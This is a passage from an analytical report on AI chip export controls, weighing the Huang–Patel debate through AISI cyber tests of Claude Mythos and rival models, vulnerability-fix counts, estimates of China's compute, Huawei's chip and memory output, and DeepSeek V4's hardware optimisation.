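The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defenses.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

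*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains that some early tests used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the partners' version was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Nearly all of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws.

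The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Glasswing had also brought a lot of new money for searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised several false alarms. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without seeing the details.

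Anthropic's first estimates of severity were probably too high as well, though a great many of the flaws were still serious. In April its contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating for 89% of the 198 reports they had checked. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of May 22, reports that reviewers had by then examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, and that 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

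### How much computing Mythos took

Huang's remark that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it" contains two claims, one about the kind of chip and one about the number used.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos does not give the model's size, the chips used to train it or the amount of training compute. The forecaster Peter Wildeford has said that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters and that Anthropic trained it on Amazon's Trainium chips, but neither of Anthropic's April documents confirms this. The Trainium claim is at least plausible, since Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips. If it is true, Nvidia did not make the chips, so Huang had no special knowledge as a supplier.

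Trainium would support the first half of Huang's statement. Trainium2, which Amazon was installing for Anthropic in large numbers in 2025, does about 670 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly two-thirds as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He also told Patel that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper-generation chips. So the individual chips may well have been ordinary.

The number of chips is much less certain, even if Wildeford has the model's size right. A common rule of thumb is that training on each token takes six operations for every parameter the model uses for that token. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token. Suppose Anthropic trained on 50 trillion tokens and an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

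| Share of the 10 trillion parameters used per token | Training compute (operations) | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | about 48,000 |
| 100% | 3 × 10²⁷ | about 960,000 |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Anthropic did, and the number of tokens is also a guess. American licenses were understood to allow a single Chinese company 100,000 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The first figure is less than half that allowance, and the second is nearly ten times as large as the allowance. Huang's "mundane amount" could therefore be about right or badly wrong, depending on numbers that Anthropic has not published.

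Zvi dismisses the claim in stronger language because he thinks Huang was using it to suggest that China has all the chips it needs. His objection seems fair, since a company with enough chips for the final training run could still have too few for experiments and for running the finished model.

### How quickly other labs caught up

OpenAI took about three weeks to roughly match the early version of Mythos, though the version that Anthropic's partners had was clearly stronger. On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5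 to the public, with safeguards against misuse, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos.

Chinese labs took longer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts.

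By that measure China was a little over three months behind, but one success in ten is a generous test. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That suggests a lag of five months. The best American models were averaging 28.5 steps by July. In a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's code, those models produced the most serious kind of attack for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 produced none.

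AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, reaches a similar conclusion about two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 had reached a level on one of the company's tests that closed models first reached in early 2026.

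The scores don't capture the effect of publishing the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how people use their models and block some users. Moonshot cannot do this once anyone can download its model, and users can remove its safeguards. In any case, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop AISI and CAISI from using it for attacks.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on October 23. It is K3 with more post-training, the training a lab does after a model has learned from its main body of data. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3, released in July, had scored 33%, so the published K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking even after Moonshot had tried to limit that skill. This fits Anthropic's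 account of Mythos, in which hacking skill came largely from getting better at programming in general.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports. The weights became public on November 4.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag may therefore be out of date. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The lag had almost gone on that test, but K3.1 Pro may still be behind at hacking.

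On the other hand, comparing released models makes the American lead look shorter than it is. According to the newsletter Natural20, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since February 24, six weeks before announcing it. A Chinese lab that is five months behind the models American labs have announced is therefore more than five months behind the models they already use internally.

### How much got fixed in time

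Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported in open-source software and how many of them maintainers have fixed. The count covers all Claude models, so it somewhat overstates Mythos's own contribution.

| Rival model | Days after the Mythos announcement | Open-source fixes by then |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (AISI's results, April 30) | 23 | no more than 97 |
| Kimi K3 (release, July 16) | 100 | between 97 and 421 |
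| Kimi K3.1 Pro (public weights, November 4) | 211 | about 629 |

The 97 comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a security mailing list in May, by which time Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws. The 421 is the dashboard's figure from when Garrity examined it, nearly five months into the project. He complained that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixes at the time, so the middle row is the least reliable.

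By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or 12%. It had found almost 38,000 candidate flaws in total, most of them still unchecked. Patel's one-month head start was far too short for fixing open-source software.

The main reason is that people have to check each finding, report it and write a fix, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. From May 22 to November 2, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21, so the number of reported but unfixed flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At three a day, fixing them would take about four years, even if Anthropic reported no more.

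This makes the project look worse than it was. Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws, and by May 22 maintainers had fixed 14% of the high and critical ones, compared with 6% of all those reported. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce. The percentage is low partly because the model found so many flaws, and each fix protects users however many other flaws the model finds. But installing the fixes takes even longer, and the count doesn't show how many users have done so.

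Companies that employ their own programmers did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code. About 50 Glasswing partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but Anthropic gave no total for the number fixed.

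Patel was therefore partly right about what a lead is for. A few months was enough for well-staffed companies to fix a lot of their software, but it did little for the volunteers whose code those companies also use. Nobody knows how many attacks the head start prevented. Epoch AI notes that some skeptics cited the release of GPT-5.5, which brought no catastrophe, as a reason to worry less. It still thinks wide access to such models would require much faster fixes.

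Huang told Patel that cyberdefense needs open models, and Moonshot gives the same reason for publishing its weights. Open models would let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is reasonable, but finding flaws is no longer the slow part of securing software. Open models would help attackers straight away, while defenders would benefit most if the models could also verify findings and write fixes that maintainers trust.

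Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models are already useful enough for hacking that restricting a closed model no longer matters much. That claim was too strong in July, because Kimi K3 failed at all 41 of the most serious attacks, but it is easier to believe now.

### How much of the lead came from chip controls

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had nothing to do with export controls, because both companies can buy all the American chips they can afford. Only the lead over Chinese labs is relevant to the controls, and that was probably four to seven months in mid-2026.

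This lag of four to seven months is much shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. If the cost of training a given model halves every six months, as Amodei guessed, the lag corresponds to having 1.6 to 2.2 times less compute. Patel cited estimates that China had a tenth of America's compute, which at that rate would put it about 20 months behind.

There are several possible reasons for the difference:

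- Chinese labs rented Nvidia chips abroad until November, so the controls restricted them less than figures for China itself suggest.
- National totals don't show how much compute a single lab puts into a single model. A country with a tenth of the chips can concentrate them.
- Chinese researchers may get more out of each chip. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said that lacking "the luxury to simply scale up compute" had forced the company to work on efficiency, according to Fortune (2026).
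- Chinese labs may have trained on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models.

Amodei's rate could also simply be wrong.

If distillation explains much of why China's lag isn't larger, the chip shortage may have held China back more than the lag suggests, and stopping distillation would lengthen America's lead without a change in chip policy. If efficiency explains it, Huang's point about clever algorithms looks stronger. The test results can't show which explanation is right.

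The controls can account for at most the whole lead of four to seven months, unless Chinese labs would otherwise have been ahead. They probably account for less, because American labs also had more money and an earlier start and would presumably have had some lead anyway. But it would be surprising if the controls had contributed nothing, because Chinese executives keep naming compute as what they lack.

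K3.1 Pro is evidence for both men's arguments. Moonshot built it by using substantially more compute to post-train a model it already had, and the hacking score rose from 33% to 81% in a little over three months. That supports Patel's view that extra compute makes a model more dangerous. It also shows that Moonshot could get the compute while the controls were in force, as Huang had predicted.

Running models for attacks is cheaper than Patel's argument implies. AISI let each model use 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones and found that Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit, so attackers do benefit from more compute. But an attempt with V4-Pro cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. A million attempts would cost about $1.2 million, which any government could afford. V4-Pro doesn't get nearly as far as Mythos, so the controls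 might still limit how many copies of the best models China can run, but they are unlikely to stop it from running a great many copies of weaker ones.

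## How much computing power China has

Patel said China has a tenth as much compute as the United States, which is much closer to the best estimates than Huang's claim that the United States has 100 times as much as anywhere else. Huawei also makes far fewer AI chips than Huang suggested, mainly because it doesn't have enough memory for them. Huang was right, however, on some points that Patel doubted.

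### Counting chips and counting operations

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s. Together, these equal only 224,000 H100s, and could do as many operations as 90,000 B200s.

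The unit ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20, which ChinaTalk thinks is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models.

Chips are also easy to confuse with dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies in one package. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. Counting each die as a finished chip would greatly overstate Huawei's output.

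### The best estimates of the total

ChinaTalk added up all the ways in which Chinese companies had obtained AI compute by about the end of 2025.

| Source of the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
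| Rented in data centers abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Company reports give a fairly good idea of legal purchases and Chinese production. For smuggling and rentals, ChinaTalk chose a plausible range for each unknown, drew values at random many times and took the middle result. It raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single news story about an alleged plot to divert Super Micro servers.

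Other estimates roughly agree. A second ChinaTalk writer started instead from how much compute Chinese labs would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median for smuggling, 660,000, which would bring the total to about 3 million. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's first three rows.

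Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, so China had access to roughly a seventh of the total. According to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that America had about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. That share would give America 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips inside China would equal 12% of America's total, or 19% with the rented ones included. Patel's "one tenth" is therefore about right for chips in China but too low for the compute that Chinese labs can use. Huang's figure of 100 is wrong by a factor of at least five, and more likely ten or more.

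The compute that Chinese labs rent abroad may be the easiest part for China to lose. It made up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, and America's November rule now restricts these rentals. ChinaTalk also doubts that the labs can use it for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such long distances. One of its readers objected that this delay hardly matters for training, and that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The objection seems right, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other.

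These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei 880,000 in 2026. If China gained only Huawei's chips that year and everyone else gained only Nvidia's, China's share would fall from 14% to about 8%. Other Chinese chipmakers and new rentals would raise that share, while Google's and Amazon's chips would lower it.

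### Whether Huawei shipped millions

When Patel doubted that China could manufacture enough chips, Huang replied that Huawei had just had the largest year in its history. Patel asked how many chips it had shipped. "A ton. Millions," Huang said.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000 for that year, after 507,000 in 2024, which adds up to about 1.3 million over two years. Counting dies instead of chips would bring the total a little closer to Huang's claim, but Epoch AI's figures for late 2024 and 2025 add up to only about 1.5 million dies.

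Huang added that "millions" was far more than Anthropic had. The Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count equal about 700,000 H100s in total. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a rough guess of fewer than 4 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. Anthropic's share is uncertain, so Huang could be right about Anthropic, but he was comparing one lab with everything Huawei had sold to dozens of customers.

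Foreign companies also made many of the parts in those chips. Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Huawei's record year was therefore weak evidence of what China can manufacture.

Huang's claim that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips also doesn't help much in judging how much computing power China has. He gave no source for it, and the term usually refers to chips made with older processes for products such as cars and appliances. Most of the factories that make them could not make an Ascend chip. ChinaTalk thought Huang exaggerated most about Chinese factories.

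### Enough processors, too little memory

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes dies for Huawei with a 7nm-class process. It produces many more faulty dies than TSMC. It is also slower. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that Huawei's Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of working dies falls exponentially as the dies get bigger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip, of which 70% work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. The same formula gives about 18% for the 665-square-millimeter dies in the 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimeter dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. This is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller.

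Even so, SMIC can probably make enough of them. About 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones fit on a wafer. At the yields above, all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 9,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck. Huang told Patel that China had "plenty of logic", meaning processors, and it does seem to have enough for the number of Ascends Huawei can finish.

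He was wrong about memory. He said that China also had plenty of HBM2, an older type of high-bandwidth memory. China did have a lot of it, but most had come from Samsung. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how much depends on the memory:

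| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Fewer than one in six of these chips would use Chinese HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR to work without it by specializing the chip for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Writing the answer and much of training need fast memory, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT.

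Even 240,000 may be too many. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a supplier. Prices also suggest a severe shortage. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported that Huawei raised the quoted price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the card offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the new price, it offers about half as much.

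Huang was mostly right that advanced HBM doesn't require EUV machines, since Micron made HBM3E, the memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, without them. But China faces obstacles besides the lack of EUV, and its HBM is still about two generations behind.

Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. In 2026 Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips would do 2.7 times as many operations per gigabyte. By 2028 it would have only 11 times as much HBM, but its chips would do 9 times as many operations per gigabyte. With very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

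These forecasts are uncertain because the industry hides much of what it does, and Epoch AI calls its own smuggling figures speculative. But even if the forecasts were off by a factor of two, Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia. Counting all types of memory, Epoch AI puts Huawei's compute output in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, with an upper bound of 6%.

### Matching 100,000 H200s

"7nm chips are essentially Hopper," Huang said. This is wrong about the manufacturing, because TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper chips with a newer, 5nm-class process. Nvidia's 7nm AI chip was the A100, which does about a third as many operations per second as the H100, a Hopper chip. Huawei's 910C gets much closer to Hopper's speed by using two large dies.

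Patel said that the 910C had between a third and a half of the H200's operations, bandwidth or memory. That estimate was mostly too low. The 910C does about 77% as many 16-bit operations as the H200, reads memory about two-thirds as fast (3.2 terabytes a second against 4.8) and has 91% as much memory. Patel's range does fit 8-bit floating-point operations, which many recent models use. The 910C has no circuits for these, so it runs them at its 16-bit speed, about 38% of the H200's 8-bit speed.

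Huang answered that the Chinese would simply use twice as many chips. The table below shows how many Ascends would match 100,000 H200s, the reported American limit for one Chinese company.

| Chip | To match 8-bit operations | To match memory bandwidth | Huawei's estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 260,000 | 150,000 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 198,000 | 120,000 | 320,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 198,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 |

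In 16-bit operations, 130,000 910Cs would be enough to replace one company's H200s, so "twice as many" is a fair summary. But to replace them in 8-bit operations, Huawei would have to use about 60% of the year's 910Cs or 950DTs.

China could easily supply the electricity. Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. Outside estimates put Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 910Cs, at about 560 kilowatts, or 1.5 per chip including the networking. The 100,000 H200s would therefore need about 130 megawatts. Huawei's chips would need 190 megawatts to match the H200s' 16-bit operations, 220 to match their bandwidth and 380 to match their 8-bit operations. The largest gap, 250 megawatts, is about 0.02% of the power that China generates on average. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that extra power would cost around $180 million a year. This is small compared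 with the billions of dollars that the chips cost, though it isn't "free", as Huang called it.

Huang was therefore right that China can make up for inefficient chips with energy. He went too far when he asked why China couldn't connect four or ten times as many chips. One lab can do that by taking a larger share of the country's chips, but the country as a whole can only connect the chips it has. This limit matters for his claim that China could train its own Mythos. Training it would take less than 3% of the compute inside China by the low guess worked out earlier (48,000 H100s for 90 days), and more than half by the high guess (960,000).

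### What networking can repair

Connecting chips can make up for slow memory. In the earlier example of a model that fills 100 gigabytes, one H200 can read the whole model 48 times a second and one 910C only 32 times. If two 910Cs each hold half of the model and read their halves at the same time, they can read the whole model up to 64 times a second. They also have to exchange intermediate results for every token, so the real gain is smaller and depends on the links between them.

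Huawei is good at building these links. The CloudMatrix 384 lets any of its chips communicate with any other at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell rack has faster links, at 900 gigabytes a second, but connects only 72 chips. The Huawei system does about 1.6 times as many operations in total as the Nvidia rack and has about twice the memory bandwidth, but it needs more than five times as many chips and nearly five times as much power.

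TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's statement that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems. That would take at least 384,000 chips, over half of the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count. China is already ganging chips together on a large scale, in the way Huang describes.

Connecting chips gets harder as the system grows. Huawei's next design connects up to 8,192 chips but can't give every pair a full-speed connection. Data sent to a distant chip may pass through several shared links, where other traffic can slow it down. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but has not published how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other. Epoch AI would need that figure to judge how well the system performs.

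The design suits mixture-of-experts models better than some others because their experts can be spread across many chips, so each chip stores less and the heaviest work stays local. Software has to arrange this well, or the chips will spend much of their time waiting for each other. A bigger system also has more parts that can fail. Epoch AI concludes that good engineering could narrow the gap in real performance, but that too few results from actual use are public to assume the gap closes.

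### Where the fifty-fold gain comes from

Patel argued that Chinese chips would fall further behind as Nvidia moved to newer manufacturing processes. Huang replied that the process matters less than Patel thought. He said transistors had improved by about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell, yet "Blackwell is 50 times Hopper."

The 75% is the gain from better manufacturing, while the 50-fold figure is the gain in energy efficiency when running models. Huang had originally announced a 35-fold gain, but he told Patel that SemiAnalysis had found it was actually 50.

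The gain in raw speed is much smaller. A B200 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, does 6.8 times as many operations with 4-bit numbers as an H100 does with 8-bit numbers. But the B300 draws about twice the power, so the gain per watt is about 3.4 times. The remaining factor of about 15 has to come from the fast links among 72 chips, better software, and the choice of model and response speed in the test.

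Software alone can account for much of this. Epoch AI notes that SemiAnalysis measured a newer Blackwell rack with two programs for serving a model. At about the same speed for each user, one produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and the other 9,228. A figure like 50 is therefore plausible in a favorable case, but it would be a mistake to apply it to training or to every use of the chip.

Huang was right that the manufacturing process explains only part of the difference between chips. Epoch AI expects that for the rest of the decade, TSMC's best processes will fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's. Huawei could copy some of Nvidia's other improvements without better factories, and it plans to stack its dies vertically to get around the limit on density. The first Ascend chip with stacked dies is due in 2030.

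However, the 50-fold figure weakens Huang's argument that China already has enough computing power. If Blackwell really is 50 times better than Hopper for running models, a country with Hopper-class chips would need 50 times as many to keep up, and "10x" would leave it far short.

### What Chinese companies say about the shortage

In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith (2026) asks why China would need Nvidia if it already had all the compute it wanted. He also notes that Huang praised Chinese researchers for inventing clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute", which is hard to reconcile with having plenty.

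The executives quoted earlier, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Moonshot, may exaggerate the shortage because they want more chips. Huawei has the opposite incentive, because it wants customers and the government to believe that it can replace Nvidia. Yet its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that Huawei sells as many Ascend chips as it can make and still falls far short of demand in China, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). He expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's somewhat later.

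Xu also said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, as far as Huawei could tell. This supports Huang's complaint that Nvidia had lost the market. But Huawei could lead the market and still not make enough chips to meet most of its customers' needs.

Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, expects six or seven Chinese labs to try to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and thinks each will need a system of roughly 200,000 chips. Together, the labs would need 1.2 million to 1.4 million chips for training alone. Huawei intends the 950DT for this work, but Xu said that large deliveries would begin only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 for 2026 may therefore be too high, and even that many would supply fewer than two of the labs.

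### When a sale adds compute and when it replaces Huawei's

Huang claims that Nvidia's chips are better and that China would manage without them. Both claims can be true only while Huawei has chips to spare, and in 2026 Huawei was sold out.

Suppose Chinese companies want the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in a year (an invented figure), and Huawei can make 900,000, about what Epoch AI expects for 2026. Without counting other chipmakers, the shortage is 600,000. Nvidia's sales add to China's computing power until they fill that gap, and only sales beyond it replace Huawei's.

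| Huawei can make | Nvidia sells | Added to China's compute | Taken from Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 900,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| 900,000 | 1 million | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| 1.5 million | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

China's situation in 2026 looks like the first two rows. A company that gets H200s may cancel its order with Huawei, but another company will buy the Ascends. So Patel was right that Huawei would not simply replace whatever Nvidia didn't sell. This assumes that Beijing allows H200 imports, which it mostly didn't.

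Each sale also supplies China with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory it finds hardest to make, even though American rules restrict sales of HBM by itself. An H200 contains 141 gigabytes of HBM, so 100,000 of them contain about 14 million gigabytes. That is more than half of the roughly 23 million gigabytes in the 240,000 Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM.

Nvidia could still hurt Huawei during the shortage by competing on price. If more Nvidia chips had prevented a 20% rise in the price of the 950DT, Huawei would have earned about $2 billion less on 320,000 cards, money it could have spent on factories and software.

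But Nvidia's sales to China during the shortage might also help Huawei sell abroad, the outcome Huang most wants to prevent. Xu said that Huawei exports very few Ascends because Chinese customers come first. If Nvidia supplied more of those customers, Huawei would have more chips left for Malaysia or the Middle East.

If Xu is right about when Chinese supply will catch up with demand, Nvidia's sales will mostly add to China's compute until after 2029. Patel was worried about the years before then.

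## DeepSeek, Huawei and dependence on American software

Huang told Patel that the day DeepSeek "comes out on Huawei first" would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". Nine days after the interview, on April 24, 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models, and within hours Huawei announced that its Ascend chips could run them. V4 also worked on Nvidia's chips that day, so it did not come out on Huawei first. But V4 is still the best available test of Huang's fear, because DeepSeek's previous big models had worked properly at launch only on Nvidia's chips.

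Patel had asked why an open model, which can run on any accelerator, would stop doing so. "Suppose it's optimized for Huawei," Huang replied.

### How developers fit a model to a chip

A model is a list of numbers, and any chip with enough memory can do the arithmetic needed to run it. How fast it runs depends on software that somebody has to write for each kind of chip. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains this work in detail. It covers two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

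Much of the work goes into writing kernels. The Ascend 950 has one kind of core for multiplying matrices and another for simpler steps such as rounding, as Shan, Quilici and Chen explain in SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026). Each kind can run its own program, and a separate engine exchanges data with other chips. A good kernel keeps the engine and both kinds of core busy at once. Nvidia's chips divide the work differently, so programmers have to rewrite Nvidia kernels for Ascend.

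The number formats a chip supports also affect how well it can run V4. DeepSeek stores the model's experts, which hold most of the parameters, in 4 bits per number and most of the rest in 8. V4-Pro would fill 800 gigabytes at 4 bits throughout and 1,600 at 8 bits. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes, enough only for the 4-bit version. A chip that can't use the 4-bit format also has to read about twice as much memory for every token. Huawei's older 910C lacks circuits even for DeepSeek's 8-bit format. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, therefore provides a converted version for older Ascend servers.

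A memory layout that suits one chip may also waste time on another. As a model works through a long text, the chip has to store information about earlier tokens. V4 compresses this information at two rates, keeping one entry for every 4 tokens in some layers and one for every 128 in others. The kernels have to find these entries quickly, and DeepSeek pads the blocks that hold them to match the units in which a chip reads its memory.

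Finally, the experts are on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups so that a chip can calculate with one group while the data for the next arrives. In its engineers' tests on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. By their formula, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second. A 910C does roughly 750 trillion, so it needs links of about 120 gigabytes a second, and Huawei's CloudMatrix system provides 400.

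Many of these choices suit weaker hardware. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro stores a tenth as much information as DeepSeek's previous model and does 27% as much arithmetic per token. Shan and colleagues think DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Ascend. But the savings help on Nvidia's chips too. The bigger threat to Nvidia is that such models will need less of the fast memory in which it leads, rather than that they will run badly on its hardware.

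### What worked on release day

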